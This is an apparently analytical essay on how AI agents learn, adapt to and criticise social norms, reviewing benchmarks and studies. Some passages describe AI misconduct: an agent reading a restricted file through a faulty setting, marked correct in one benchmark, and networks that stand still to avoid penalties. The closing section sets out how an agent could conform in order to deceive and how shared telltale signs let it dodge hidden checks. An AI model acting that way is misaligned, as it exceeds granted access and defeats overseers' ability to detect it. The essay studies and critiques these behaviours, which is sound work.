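Suppose an agent is standing beside an apple in a neighbour's territory, ignoring everything that happens later. Without a rule, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If a rule forbids taking it and the penalty is 1, both actions are worth 0, so the probability rises to 0.5. Each time a learner sees an agent walk past, its odds that the rule exists increase by a factor of 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86. Starting from a probability of 0.05, the learner needs ten such observations to reach 0.95.

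Oldenburg and Tan gave the learner 68 candidate rules. Any combination of them might be in force, which makes 2⁶⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²⁰. The learner can't check them all, so it updates its belief in each rule separately, as if that rule were the only one. With this shortcut, called a mean-field approximation, the learner cannot conclude that one rule explains an action and makes the others unnecessary. If a cleaner cleans the river when 45% of it is dirty, the rules "clean above 30%", "clean above 35%" and "clean above 40%" can all gain support.

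### What the newcomer learned

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. Over 300 steps, it came to believe that most of these norms were in force. It had the most trouble learning the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, which it gave an average probability of only 0.4. A farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the learner often took a farmer's failure to pay as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

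The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had accepted roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. On average, it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. It accepted more real and more spurious norms as it observed more. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the rules it had accepted were real.

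Some of the spurious rules were harmless because they followed logically from real ones. Others repeated the lawn mistake. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving then was forbidden. In a human group, an agent like this would probably be needlessly cautious more often than it offended people.

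Oldenburg and Tan also compared groups whose experienced members followed all five norms with groups whose members followed none. The groups with norms collected more reward and had fewer dried-up apple fields. This shows that these norms were useful, but the learner did not need to know that to adopt them.

### Turnover, and starting without norms

Oldenburg and Tan tested whether norms can outlive the agents that first held them. They used six agents, two in each role, that died at a fixed age and were replaced by novices with only weak beliefs about the norms. A prohibition on eating apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but lifespans of 600 steps were not enough to pass on obligations reliably.

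One reason is that a novice could learn the prohibition from five other agents, but a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. Sampling probably also made the obligation harder to learn, because an agent redrew its rules every ten steps and went back to collecting apples if the obligation it was fulfilling was not among them. Younger agents therefore saw the duty completed less often, and their belief in the obligation stayed weak.

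The last experiment began with three novices and no established norms. Each novice tried out rules by sampling. If one happened to obey a rule for a while, the others had some reason to believe in that rule and became more likely to try it too. In this way the agents came to agree on a set of norms without any punishment.

Many of these norms were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the built-in penalty, which makes agents follow any rule they believe is in force, whatever its effects. The agents have something like Bicchieri's empirical expectations, since they comply because they think the others do. But they don't disapprove when others break a norm, and the model has nothing corresponding to her normative expectations.

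### How fair is the comparison with trial and error?

Oldenburg and Tan say that their approach needs orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learning, which most agents in the previous section used. A model-free agent adjusts its policy from rewards without planning from a model of the world. The gap looks enormous, at 300 steps for Oldenburg and Tan's approach against millions for model-free learning.

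However, they did not train a model-free agent in their own world. The figure of millions of steps comes from an earlier study of conventions by Köster and others. Model-free agents also tend to have much more to learn in those steps, including how to move.

The Bayesian learner began with most of this knowledge. It could see the whole world, had a reasonably accurate model of how the world worked, and knew what apples were worth to the others. Above all, its list of 68 candidates included all five real norms. Oldenburg and Tan generated the list by combining a few features of the world, such as the amount of dirt, the number of nearby apples and an agent's role. The learner could not have discovered a norm outside the list, such as a ban on blue hats. Each rule had a prior probability of 0.05, so the expected number of norms was 68 × 0.05 = 3.4, not far from the actual five.

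The advantage in speed is probably real, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from Bayesian reasoning and how much from the designers' head start. A fairer test would first train a model-free agent with memory in many groups that had different norms. Both agents would then get 300 steps in a new group. This test would also come close to measuring competence as Hadfield defines it.

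Outside a simulation, nobody can write down every rule a group might have. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could help by judging in advance which norms are likely, or by translating written rules into a form a planner can use. Although a language model can easily describe a ban on blue hats, it would still have to work out from people's behaviour whether a particular group has one.

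## How well do current agents learn unfamiliar norms?

Language models are trained on text about so many norms that a model may seem to learn a norm when it is only recalling it. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they predicted familiar norms better than nearly all individual people. They are weaker at predicting how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four models estimated how people in a given society would rate acts such as arguing at a party, and their estimates understated the differences between societies.

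Both studies measure stored knowledge, but someone starting work at a care home must learn things that no text contains. These include which routes across the common room disturb the residents, when anyone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. New staff learn them by watching and by making mistakes that others correct. *NormGym* opens with this example and tests models on norms so arbitrary that remembering other norms helps little.

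### Fifty rules for a café

The newcomer in NormGym enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. It has two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving by a door, and it has to complete them under a norm that nobody states. The 50 norms are all silly rules and come in four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
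- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when agents may move. Under one of them, nobody may move on a turn divisible by three.
- Coordination norms (16) fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag or climb like a staircase.
- Allocation norms (11) settle who may use what. Under one, agents in orange shirts sit at the top left, green at the bottom left and blue at the bottom right.

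An agent can always make a forbidden move, but a red cross then marks the agent for one step, which the other agents can see. At least one of the scripted agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can learn from other agents' breaches as well as its own. It has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it writes down its best guess. It takes the last guess, with a confidence score, into the test.

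The test has three new episodes in the café and three in another layout, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by luck. Joint success means completing both errands without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Errands completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
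| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| Reinforcement learner, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Reinforcement learner, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best result for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

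The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, lost only a few points in an unfamiliar layout, which suggests that when they succeeded they had learned a rule and not just a route. In the café, Claude Opus 5 did better with queue norms (66.7% of episodes) than with allocation norms (30.3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms (48.5%) than with queue norms (20.8%). Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm.

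The human figure counts only the best person on each norm, so it doesn't show how people and models compare on average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, an average of four people per norm. If every person had a 41% chance of success on every norm, at least one of four would succeed 1 − 0.59⁴ = 88% of the time, even though the average person would be doing worse than Claude Opus 5. The researchers collected these results to check that people could solve the tasks.

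### Knowing the norm and following it

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 56.0% of café episodes without the norm in its prompt and in 9.3% with it, so about five in six of its failures came from not knowing the norm. Most of the remaining failures must be breaches of a norm it had been given, because it completed nearly all the errands. They were concentrated in the procedure and allocation families, where an agent often has to count turns or track who is sitting where, so they look more like mistakes than unwillingness to follow the norm.

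The rewards in *NormGym* give an agent no reason to resist following the norm. It earns 10 for each errand and loses 20 for each breach, so a single breach cancels everything it can earn, and the red cross marks every breach. Holmes's bad man, who obeys only to avoid the penalty, would do as well here as someone who accepts the rule. *NormGym* is therefore a fairly clean test of norm recognition, but it doesn't show what the same models would do if breaking the norm earned more than following it, or if nobody was watching.

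### Reinforcement learners that stood still

The two reinforcement learners in the table are deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. The researchers trained a new network for each norm, over a million steps, and then tested it on that norm.

Without penalties for breaches or collisions, the simple network completed every errand in the café but rarely followed the norm, with a joint success of 6.7%. With the penalties, it completed only 10.7% of errands. Both kinds of network then waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of test episodes they never moved. Waiting reduces the reward by only 0.1 a step, so a network that hasn't learned which moves are forbidden can limit its losses by hardly moving. An extra reward for getting closer to the goal increased the number of errands completed but did not reliably improve joint success.

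These low scores are very weak evidence that agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning cannot recognise norms. Each network was the only learner in a café of scripted agents, so this was single-agent training. It also had about a thousandth of the experience of Köster's berry agents, which did learn their taboos. Some norms required more memory than the networks had. For example, one norm forbade moving three turns in a row, and a network that saw only its latest move could obey it only by waiting more often than the norm required.

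Most importantly, each network encountered only one norm, so it had no opportunity to learn how to pick up norms in general. The fairer test proposed in the previous section would provide that opportunity by training each network in many groups.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models' guesses at the norm improved quickly over about the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving crosses. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the guesses from 1 to 7, and human raters agreed with about 70% of the grades they checked. Guesses improved most after a model's own breach, less after another agent's breach, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

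In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a minimum distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this imaginary rule 173 times without receiving a cross. Every breach of a real rule brings a cross, so the first of those moves was enough to refute the imaginary one. The model dropped it only when it received a cross itself. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner had the opposite weakness, as it could learn only from what others did.

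Most participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes. *NormGym* treats this difference between people and models as a limitation of current models. It probably is one, but the set-up may exaggerate it. The model's own crosses appear in the text of its prompt, and its memory keeps up to five older ones. Another agent's cross appears only in the picture for that step, and the memory template has no entry for it. A model may therefore fail to recall other agents' crosses because it received no record of them. Recording those crosses in the prompt in the same way as the model's own would show how much of the gap remains.

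Models also tended to infer too many rules. Another analysis split each final guess into separate rules. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more, and 43% of its rules were spurious, meaning neither part of the norm nor implied by it. When the norm was a queue that had to bend left, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. As with Oldenburg and Tan's learner, such rules often do little harm, which helps explain why Claude Opus 5 still had the highest score.

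Training on norms helped a little. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. The best results came from training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from about 53% to 84%, but in the full test its joint success rose only from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 episodes out of 51. It still learned almost nothing from what happened to other agents. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of what the same training would do for a large one.

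### A debate with a hidden entry rule

*Reading the Room* uses silence instead of the red cross. The paper and *NormGym* are both preprints and share two authors, Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek, so neither independently confirms the other.

The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, which joins two other models in discussing 50 hard multiple-choice questions. The other two follow a norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. If the newcomer's message follows the norm too, they share their answers and reasoning, which makes the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the questions go on.

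A newcomer given only a record of its last ten debates failed to learn the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't help much. But the newcomer's instructions never mention norms. It is told to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage, which encourages it to be diplomatic rather than look for a missing emoji.

The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a further model that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

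- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the style of earlier conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the norm and then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares messages that members answered with messages that they refused to answer.
- The theory-of-mind module also estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the underlying model. It followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Also asking the theory-of-mind module to guess what members thought of the newcomer raised its score from 20.0% to 21.1% on a sample of six norms, but required 40% more model calls when updating its guess.

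The type of norm mattered too. Modules did best on norms that only required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase (61%) and badly on those that required a word to appear an exact number of times (17%). This gap is hard to interpret, because a model may know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Some differences have nothing to do with the rule's difficulty. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the required word.

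### Copying what nobody enforces

Members of a real group have habits as well as norms. To test whether models could tell habits from norms, the researchers gave individual members of the debate quirks that nobody enforced, such as always including a star. Psychologists call copying unnecessary actions "over-imitation".

Modules that followed the norm better also copied more of these quirks, and many modules copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm required only the lightning bolt, but the theory-of-mind module's description also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The modules that attend to refusals also copied quirks, though somewhat less.

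A newcomer that planned its messages could have identified the norm with two of them, provided it knew that exactly one of those four features was the norm. It would first send a message with only the bolt and the star. If the others answered, the norm would be one of those two; if they stayed silent, it would be "side" or "velmish". A second message with just one of the two remaining candidates would identify the norm. The newcomer takes part in the debate often enough to send both messages, but the modules work from whatever conversations they have and don't plan experiments.

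Direct Edit's copying is weaker evidence of a failure to understand norms than the other modules' copying. Direct Edit was prompted for a message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and a star is one of those patterns. The other modules were prompted for the rule that the group requires.

Next, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet. Copying a sonnet leaves little room for an answer, so a newcomer that could recognise a quirk would leave it out. But accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, lost more than half its score on both.

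Children over-imitate too, often because they take an adult's pointless action to be a norm. But *Reading the Room* cites work by the psychologist Stefanie Keupp and her colleagues, who found that preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost. The comparison is loose, since the children weren't joining a debate or counting words, but it does show that copying too much isn't in itself a sign of incompetence. Unlike the children, these models don't seem to copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

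### Why the café test found little copying

*NormGym* also tests for over-imitation, and its result is much more reassuring. The researchers used eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after each step. The model kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It scored lower on the two that forbade using a particular door. On one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

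An obvious difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than Gemma 3 4B or the models in the debate's modules. The check also covered only norms that the model had already learned perfectly, and a harder norm might have made it easier to distract.

The sanctions also differ in how clearly they identify the offence. A red cross appears on the offender at the moment of the offence. If GPT-5.6 Sol leaves by a different door from everyone else and no cross appears, it has direct evidence that using the shared door is only a habit. "No response" comes after a whole message and could refer to anything in it or missing from it. Most human disapproval is probably clearer than "no response" but less clear than a red cross.

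The two studies differed in both the strength of the model and whether sanctions were silent, so nobody can yet say which matters more. Running the debate with GPT-5.6 Sol would help separate the two. If it still copied the sonnets, the problem would lie more in silent sanctions than in weak models.

### Noticing that there is a norm to learn

Models may also miss a norm because they don't check for one. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models on invented group chats whose members followed an unstated norm. In one kind of chat, friends answer bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. Each model wrote the next message, and another model judged whether it fit the norm.

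Claude Fable 5 complied with the norm in 47.4% of the 38 chats when told only to reply. Its compliance rose to 81.6% when the instructions mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, without saying what it was. With the same hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. These two models could evidently infer most of the norms but often didn't do so unprompted. The hint had little effect on GPT-5.5's compliance and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's.

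This affects how to interpret the scores from the other tests. *NormGym* tells the newcomer that a norm may apply and explains what the red cross means, so Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3% while knowing what to look for. The memory-only newcomer in *Reading the Room* had no such hint, and part of its failure may come from that. LoSoNA, however, is small, and its chats contain no sanctions. A Gemini model judged the answers, which may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro. The norms are also ordinary ones that a model could know from its training text, so the task is closer to recognising which familiar norm applies than to learning a new one.

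*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), an earlier benchmark from two of the same researchers, placed six models in simulated group chats where the other members showed disapproval when a model broke a norm. The models had no hint beforehand that the norm existed. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after 84.3% of these sanctions, for example by apologising or changing its tone. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so after 79.7%, and the four open models after 58% to 72%. Models responded to direct criticism more often than to mockery (80% against 61%). A model can apologise without knowing what it did wrong, so these rates don't measure whether it learned the norm.

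There is also some evidence that models learn from others. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often other members had demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach, the smaller the share of its later actions that broke it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open models showed no such pattern. This seems to conflict with *NormGym*, where models learned little from others' compliance, but the correlation has another possible explanation. If a norm suits a model's usual style, its first breach will tend to come late, after many demonstrations, and later breaches will be rare whether or not it learned anything.

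Average compliance across the six models was 99% when the group's norm was informal address and 64% when it was formal address, and every model showed a large gap in that direction. When a model keeps using first names in a group that uses titles, its messages alone are not enough to determine whether it failed to detect the norm or detected it and reverted to its usual style.

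## Can agents apply a norm to new cases, change it or reject it?

An AI moderator may know that an online forum bans a certain slur and still enforce the rule badly. It may ban someone for a use of the word that the people who wrote the rule never had in mind, or keep enforcing that forum's rules when it starts work on a second one. It may also enforce a rule that no decent person would enforce. To avoid these mistakes, it has to be able to extend a norm to an unforeseen case, switch to a different norm, and judge that a norm is bad. An agent could pick up a group's norms quickly, as the café and debate experiments required, and still lack all three abilities.

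### The reclaimed slur

Edelman and colleagues illustrate failed adaptation with an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed as a mark of identity. In one table they attribute this failure to methods such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, and in another to writing values down as text. The second explanation fits better, because the moderator recognises the rule well enough to apply it to every post that contains the word. It fails to take into account that the rule exists to prevent abuse and that this post isn't abusive.

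*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of contractualism for AI systems as a remedy. Contractualism is a family of moral theories on which a rule is acceptable if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since this is rarely possible, an agent can use virtual bargaining. It lists the people affected and the ways of handling the case, then simulates the agreement those people would reach.

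One way to score an agreement is the Nash product, which multiplies together what each party gains compared with having no agreement. If one party gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the others gain. In the moderator's case, having no agreement might mean that the two sides leave for separate forums. With invented numbers, the simulation could look like this:

| Rule | Gain to members who reclaim the word | Gain to members who fear abuse | Product |
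|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every use | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Allow every use | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it only when people use it of themselves | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The simulated parties choose the exception. The moderator can then universalise, asking what would happen if everyone acted on the new rule. Abusers might pretend to belong to the minority. If that reduces the second group's gain from 3 to 1, the product of the gains under the exception falls to 3, and a complete ban is better. The moderator would then need a way to tell real reclaiming from pretence, such as checking a member's posting history, before allowing the exception.

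The result also depends on who takes part in the simulated negotiation. Someone who enjoys using the slur as an insult is affected too, and would refuse any ban. In the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's version of contractualism, a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes modelling virtual bargaining as an exchange of reasons that meet Scanlon's standards. The abuser's enjoyment probably isn't a good enough reason to reject the ban, but that is a moral judgment that can't be reached by multiplying gains.

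### When should an agent stop and think?

Simulating a negotiation over every post would be wasteful. Levine and colleagues therefore want an agent to choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the computation, time and information the method uses. Applying a stored rule uses the least of these resources, and asking real people, for example through a citizens' assembly, uses the most.

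Suppose we deduct 1 point for each simulation, and a simulation improves the outcome by 5 points when the post reclaims the slur but by none when the post is abusive. Simulating every case is worthwhile only if more than one post in five reclaims the slur. Otherwise the moderator should apply the ban by default and simulate only the cases that look unusual. This requires the moderator to detect unusual cases before simulating them. A moderator that only searches posts for the forbidden word will treat a reclaimed slur as an ordinary violation and apply the ban.

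Levine and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini on stories about whether to break a rule. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to interfere with his absent neighbour's property. In an easy case, the stranger offers Hank ten cents to pour concrete down the drains. In a hard one, the stranger offers him $1 million to replace a flower with a plastic one, and the neighbour would presumably agree in return for a share of the money. Another 240 stories, half of them hard, put AI agents in similar positions.

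Models prompted to apply only the obvious rules used few words and did well on easy cases, but badly on hard ones. When prompted to simulate a bargain, they were nearly perfect on both, but wrote the most. A prompt to choose between the two methods gave results in between, and helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. Models that answered only yes or no were reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases.

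The high scores show that models can carry out virtual bargaining when told to, but they are poor evidence that the method's conclusions are right, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves by asking what would bring mutual benefit. The correct answer in every hard case was to break the rule, and the bargaining prompt told models to maximise mutual benefit and disregard prior assumptions about rights.

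In one of the hard cases, an AI research assistant needs a figure from a colleague's restricted folder to win a $1 million grant. The colleague is unreachable, but a faulty setting lets the assistant read the file. The answer marked correct is to read it. Universalising would favour leaving it closed, because if every AI assistant opened restricted files whenever it predicted that the owner would agree, nobody could rely on a restriction. But models were instructed to assume that their answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent, which removes this objection. A deployed assistant may face thousands of similar cases and treat them alike, so its policy matters more than any single decision.

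Models may also reason this way only when asked. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examined GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In 621 cases where a model kept to one moral framework throughout, that framework was never contractarianism, a close relative of contractualism. All three could produce contractarian reasoning when instructed to.

A moderator trained only on reward could also learn the exception if it can observe who is speaking and loses reward when members protest against an unfair ban, but it would have to ban some people unfairly first. The main practical advantage of contractualist reasoning is that an agent that simulates the protest in advance could get the first case right.

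### Two fair norms that clash

An agent may also need to switch norms even when its own norm is reasonable. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that different companies train separately and then deploy to deal with one another. Its simplest game is an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

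Suppose Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. Bach gives the largest total, and Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to pick the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and these payoffs have the highest product. Each choice maximises a different welfare function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes by how well everyone does. All three functions are impartial, since swapping the players' names wouldn't change the scores.

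Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods designed to produce cooperation. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish a partner that defects. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, takes no explicit welfare function, but each agent allows for the effect of its behaviour on what its partner learns. They tried these methods in four games:

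- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious goal.
- In the Coin Game, a player gains 1 from any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both do best if each takes only its own.
- The repeated concert game has the unequal payoffs described above.
- In an unequal Coin Game, some coins require both players to collect them together but benefit one player more. Other coins are available only to the player of the matching colour.

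In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally cooperated even with partners they hadn't trained with. In the two unequal games, they did slightly worse with new partners that followed the same welfare function and much worse with new partners that followed a different one. The exception was LOLA in the unequal Coin Game, because most agents there learned similar, fairly egalitarian behaviour.

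Tit-for-tat agents in the unequal Coin Game also mistook some of their partners' attempts at fairness for defection and punished those partners. An agent that made this mistake in a human group would punish people for following a reasonable norm that differed from its own. It would need to recognise that norm to respond sensibly.

### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts a set of welfare functions instead of one. If its partner appears to be following a different acceptable function, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that a disagreement about fairness can't explain. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common, and results in the unequal Coin Game improved significantly when at least one agent was adaptive.

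But a flexible agent can lose out to a stubborn one. With the payoffs above, and ignoring the first few failed meetings, the players would get these average results:

| | Second player accepts either concert | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player accepts either concert | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| First player insists on Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each player does better by insisting when the other is flexible, and by being flexible when the other insists. The players originally disagreed over concerts, and now they disagree over who should give way. Stastny and colleagues allow for higher-order norms that would settle such disputes, but agents could disagree about these too.

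The experiments also make switching easier than it would be in practice. Agents know each other's rewards, and the designers write the list of welfare functions and the procedure for changing between them. The agents can therefore switch only to norms on the list and can't work out a new one. Still, the results show that agents trained with reinforcement learning can learn a cooperative norm well but fail to cooperate with strangers because they follow it too rigidly.

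### How a few agents can change a convention

A group may change its convention while an agent is a member. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in groups of identical language models, usually with 24 agents in each (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group.

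Agents using each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, settled on shared letters. Some letters became the shared choice more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents began almost evenly divided but came to favour M. On its third turn, an agent chose M 85% of the time if it had failed with M and then Q, but chose Q only 45% of the time if it had failed with Q and then M. Testing one agent on its first move would not have revealed this bias.

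Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. A single committed agent in a group of 48 overturned one Llama 3 convention, while overturning one Llama 2 convention required two thirds of the group to be committed. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25% of the group. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

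Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that nobody can distinguish these results from those of models reproducing training data about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents have to adapt to whatever conventions they encounter, whereas a model relying on memorised training data would choose a predetermined symbol regardless of the game.

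*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a newer test of twelve models, gives some support to both sides. Six models reached a convention at the earliest point the test could detect. In the five of these with surviving detailed records, agents matched in each of the first twenty encounters by choosing the first name on the list. They agreed because they shared a default rather than because they had adapted to one another. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for each agent, so this shortcut cannot explain their results.

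The newer test yielded tipping-point estimates for seven models. Two changed convention when 20% of agents were committed to an alternative, and five needed 30% or more, so none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two other models never changed convention at any proportion tested, and two formed no convention at all. An AI agent might therefore keep a convention after people have dropped it, or drop it while most people still follow it.

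Agents need very little understanding to change convention in this game. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live language models with policies extracted from them, which choose between two names based on the last five encounters. These policies closely reproduce the live models' behaviour. They include no measure of whether a new convention is better than the old one, and neither is better because the names are arbitrary letters.

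Letters are also conventions rather than social norms in Bicchieri's sense, since no agent disapproves of another's choice. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers studying language-model societies need to observe agents' expectations about what others do and approve of, as well as their behaviour. A group's switch to a new letter is therefore weak evidence that agents could revise a norm about fairness or harm.

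### Could a reward-trained agent criticise a norm?

An agent that is very good at learning norms may also enforce bad ones very effectively. Suppose a norm gives nine members of a group a reward of 2 each and takes 9 from the tenth, and the nine punish anyone who objects. An agent among the nine has no reason to oppose the norm if it maximises only its own reward. If it maximises the group's total reward instead, it will still support the norm, because the norm raises that total by 18 − 9 = 9.

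The tenth agent will probably learn to evade the norm or leave, but this isn't criticism, just as a thief doesn't criticise a norm against theft by evading it. To criticise the norm, an agent needs a standard other than its own gain. Designers could supply one by rewarding agents for helping the worst-off, as Woodgate and colleagues did, and then all ten agents might oppose the norm. But they would be applying their designers' standard rather than one they had learned from the group.

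Sanctions might also teach an agent to criticise some norms. Many groups approve of people who expose unfairness, and people often criticise one norm by appealing to another that the group already accepts. An agent with language could learn to do the same, for example by pointing out that taking from the tenth member contradicts the group's rule of equal treatment. But it would have difficulty learning to oppose a norm if all the group's other norms supported that norm and everyone punished the agent for questioning it.

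Bayesian norm learners have a similar problem. Oldenburg and Tan's agents follow any rule they believe is in force, so a better method of inferring norms would make them follow bad norms more reliably.

The welfare functions that Stastny and colleagues use can exclude some bad norms. In their example, one outcome is worth 15 to the first player and 10 to the second, and another is worth 1 and 11. The second player slightly prefers the 1 and 11 outcome, but it has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player. No impartial welfare function would rank it higher, so an agent could refuse to adopt a norm that leads to it. The norm that exploits the tenth member would still pass this test, because it produces a larger total, which a utilitarian function ranks higher. The test also doesn't protect anyone whose welfare the designers left out of the calculation.

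Virtual bargaining gives a clearer objection to that norm if the ten start without it, because the tenth member would lose 9 by agreeing and so would refuse. But if the norm is already in place, the others would refuse to abolish it, because each would lose 2. Levine and colleagues measure gains from a point at which nobody cooperates, which avoids treating an existing injustice as a fair starting position. In a real society, people may disagree about what that point would be.

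Edelman and colleagues want thick models to distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. They suggest that a new norm might count as better if it reliably lets a group reach better equilibria, or that a new value might improve on an older one by correcting its error or omission. In their example, principles of universal dignity justify society's rejection of slavery. An agent with a model of those principles could criticise slavery even if everyone around it enforced the practice. However, thick models deliberately leave communities free to choose their values, so an agent whose community rejected universal dignity might not be given that principle.

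An agent that judges a norm to be bad also has to decide what it should do about it. The assistant trying to get its colleague's file could ask someone with authority over the folder and report the faulty setting. The moderator could pause a ban and ask the people affected. Contractualist methods already include asking real people, and doing so is safer than letting an agent break any rule it rejects on the basis of its own simulation.

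### Conforming in order to deceive

An agent may also follow norms to win trust that it intends to abuse. Skill at recognising norms makes this problem worse, because the agent knows what behaviour will reassure people.

Reward alone can produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of reward at each of 20 steps to appear trustworthy, then gains 50 by betraying the group. With a discount factor of 0.95, the sacrifices are worth about 12.8 at the start and the betrayal about 17.9, so the deception brings a net gain. With a factor of 0.9, the figures are about 8.8 and 6.1, so it brings a net loss. Agents that plan further ahead may therefore have more reason to behave well at first and betray the group later.

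Open observation can't distinguish an agent like this from an honest one, since both comply when watched. Hidden checks can help. If each check has a 30% chance of catching the agent, ten independent checks will catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if all ten share the same telltale sign, an agent that recognises one will recognise them all, and the chance of catching it stays at 30%.

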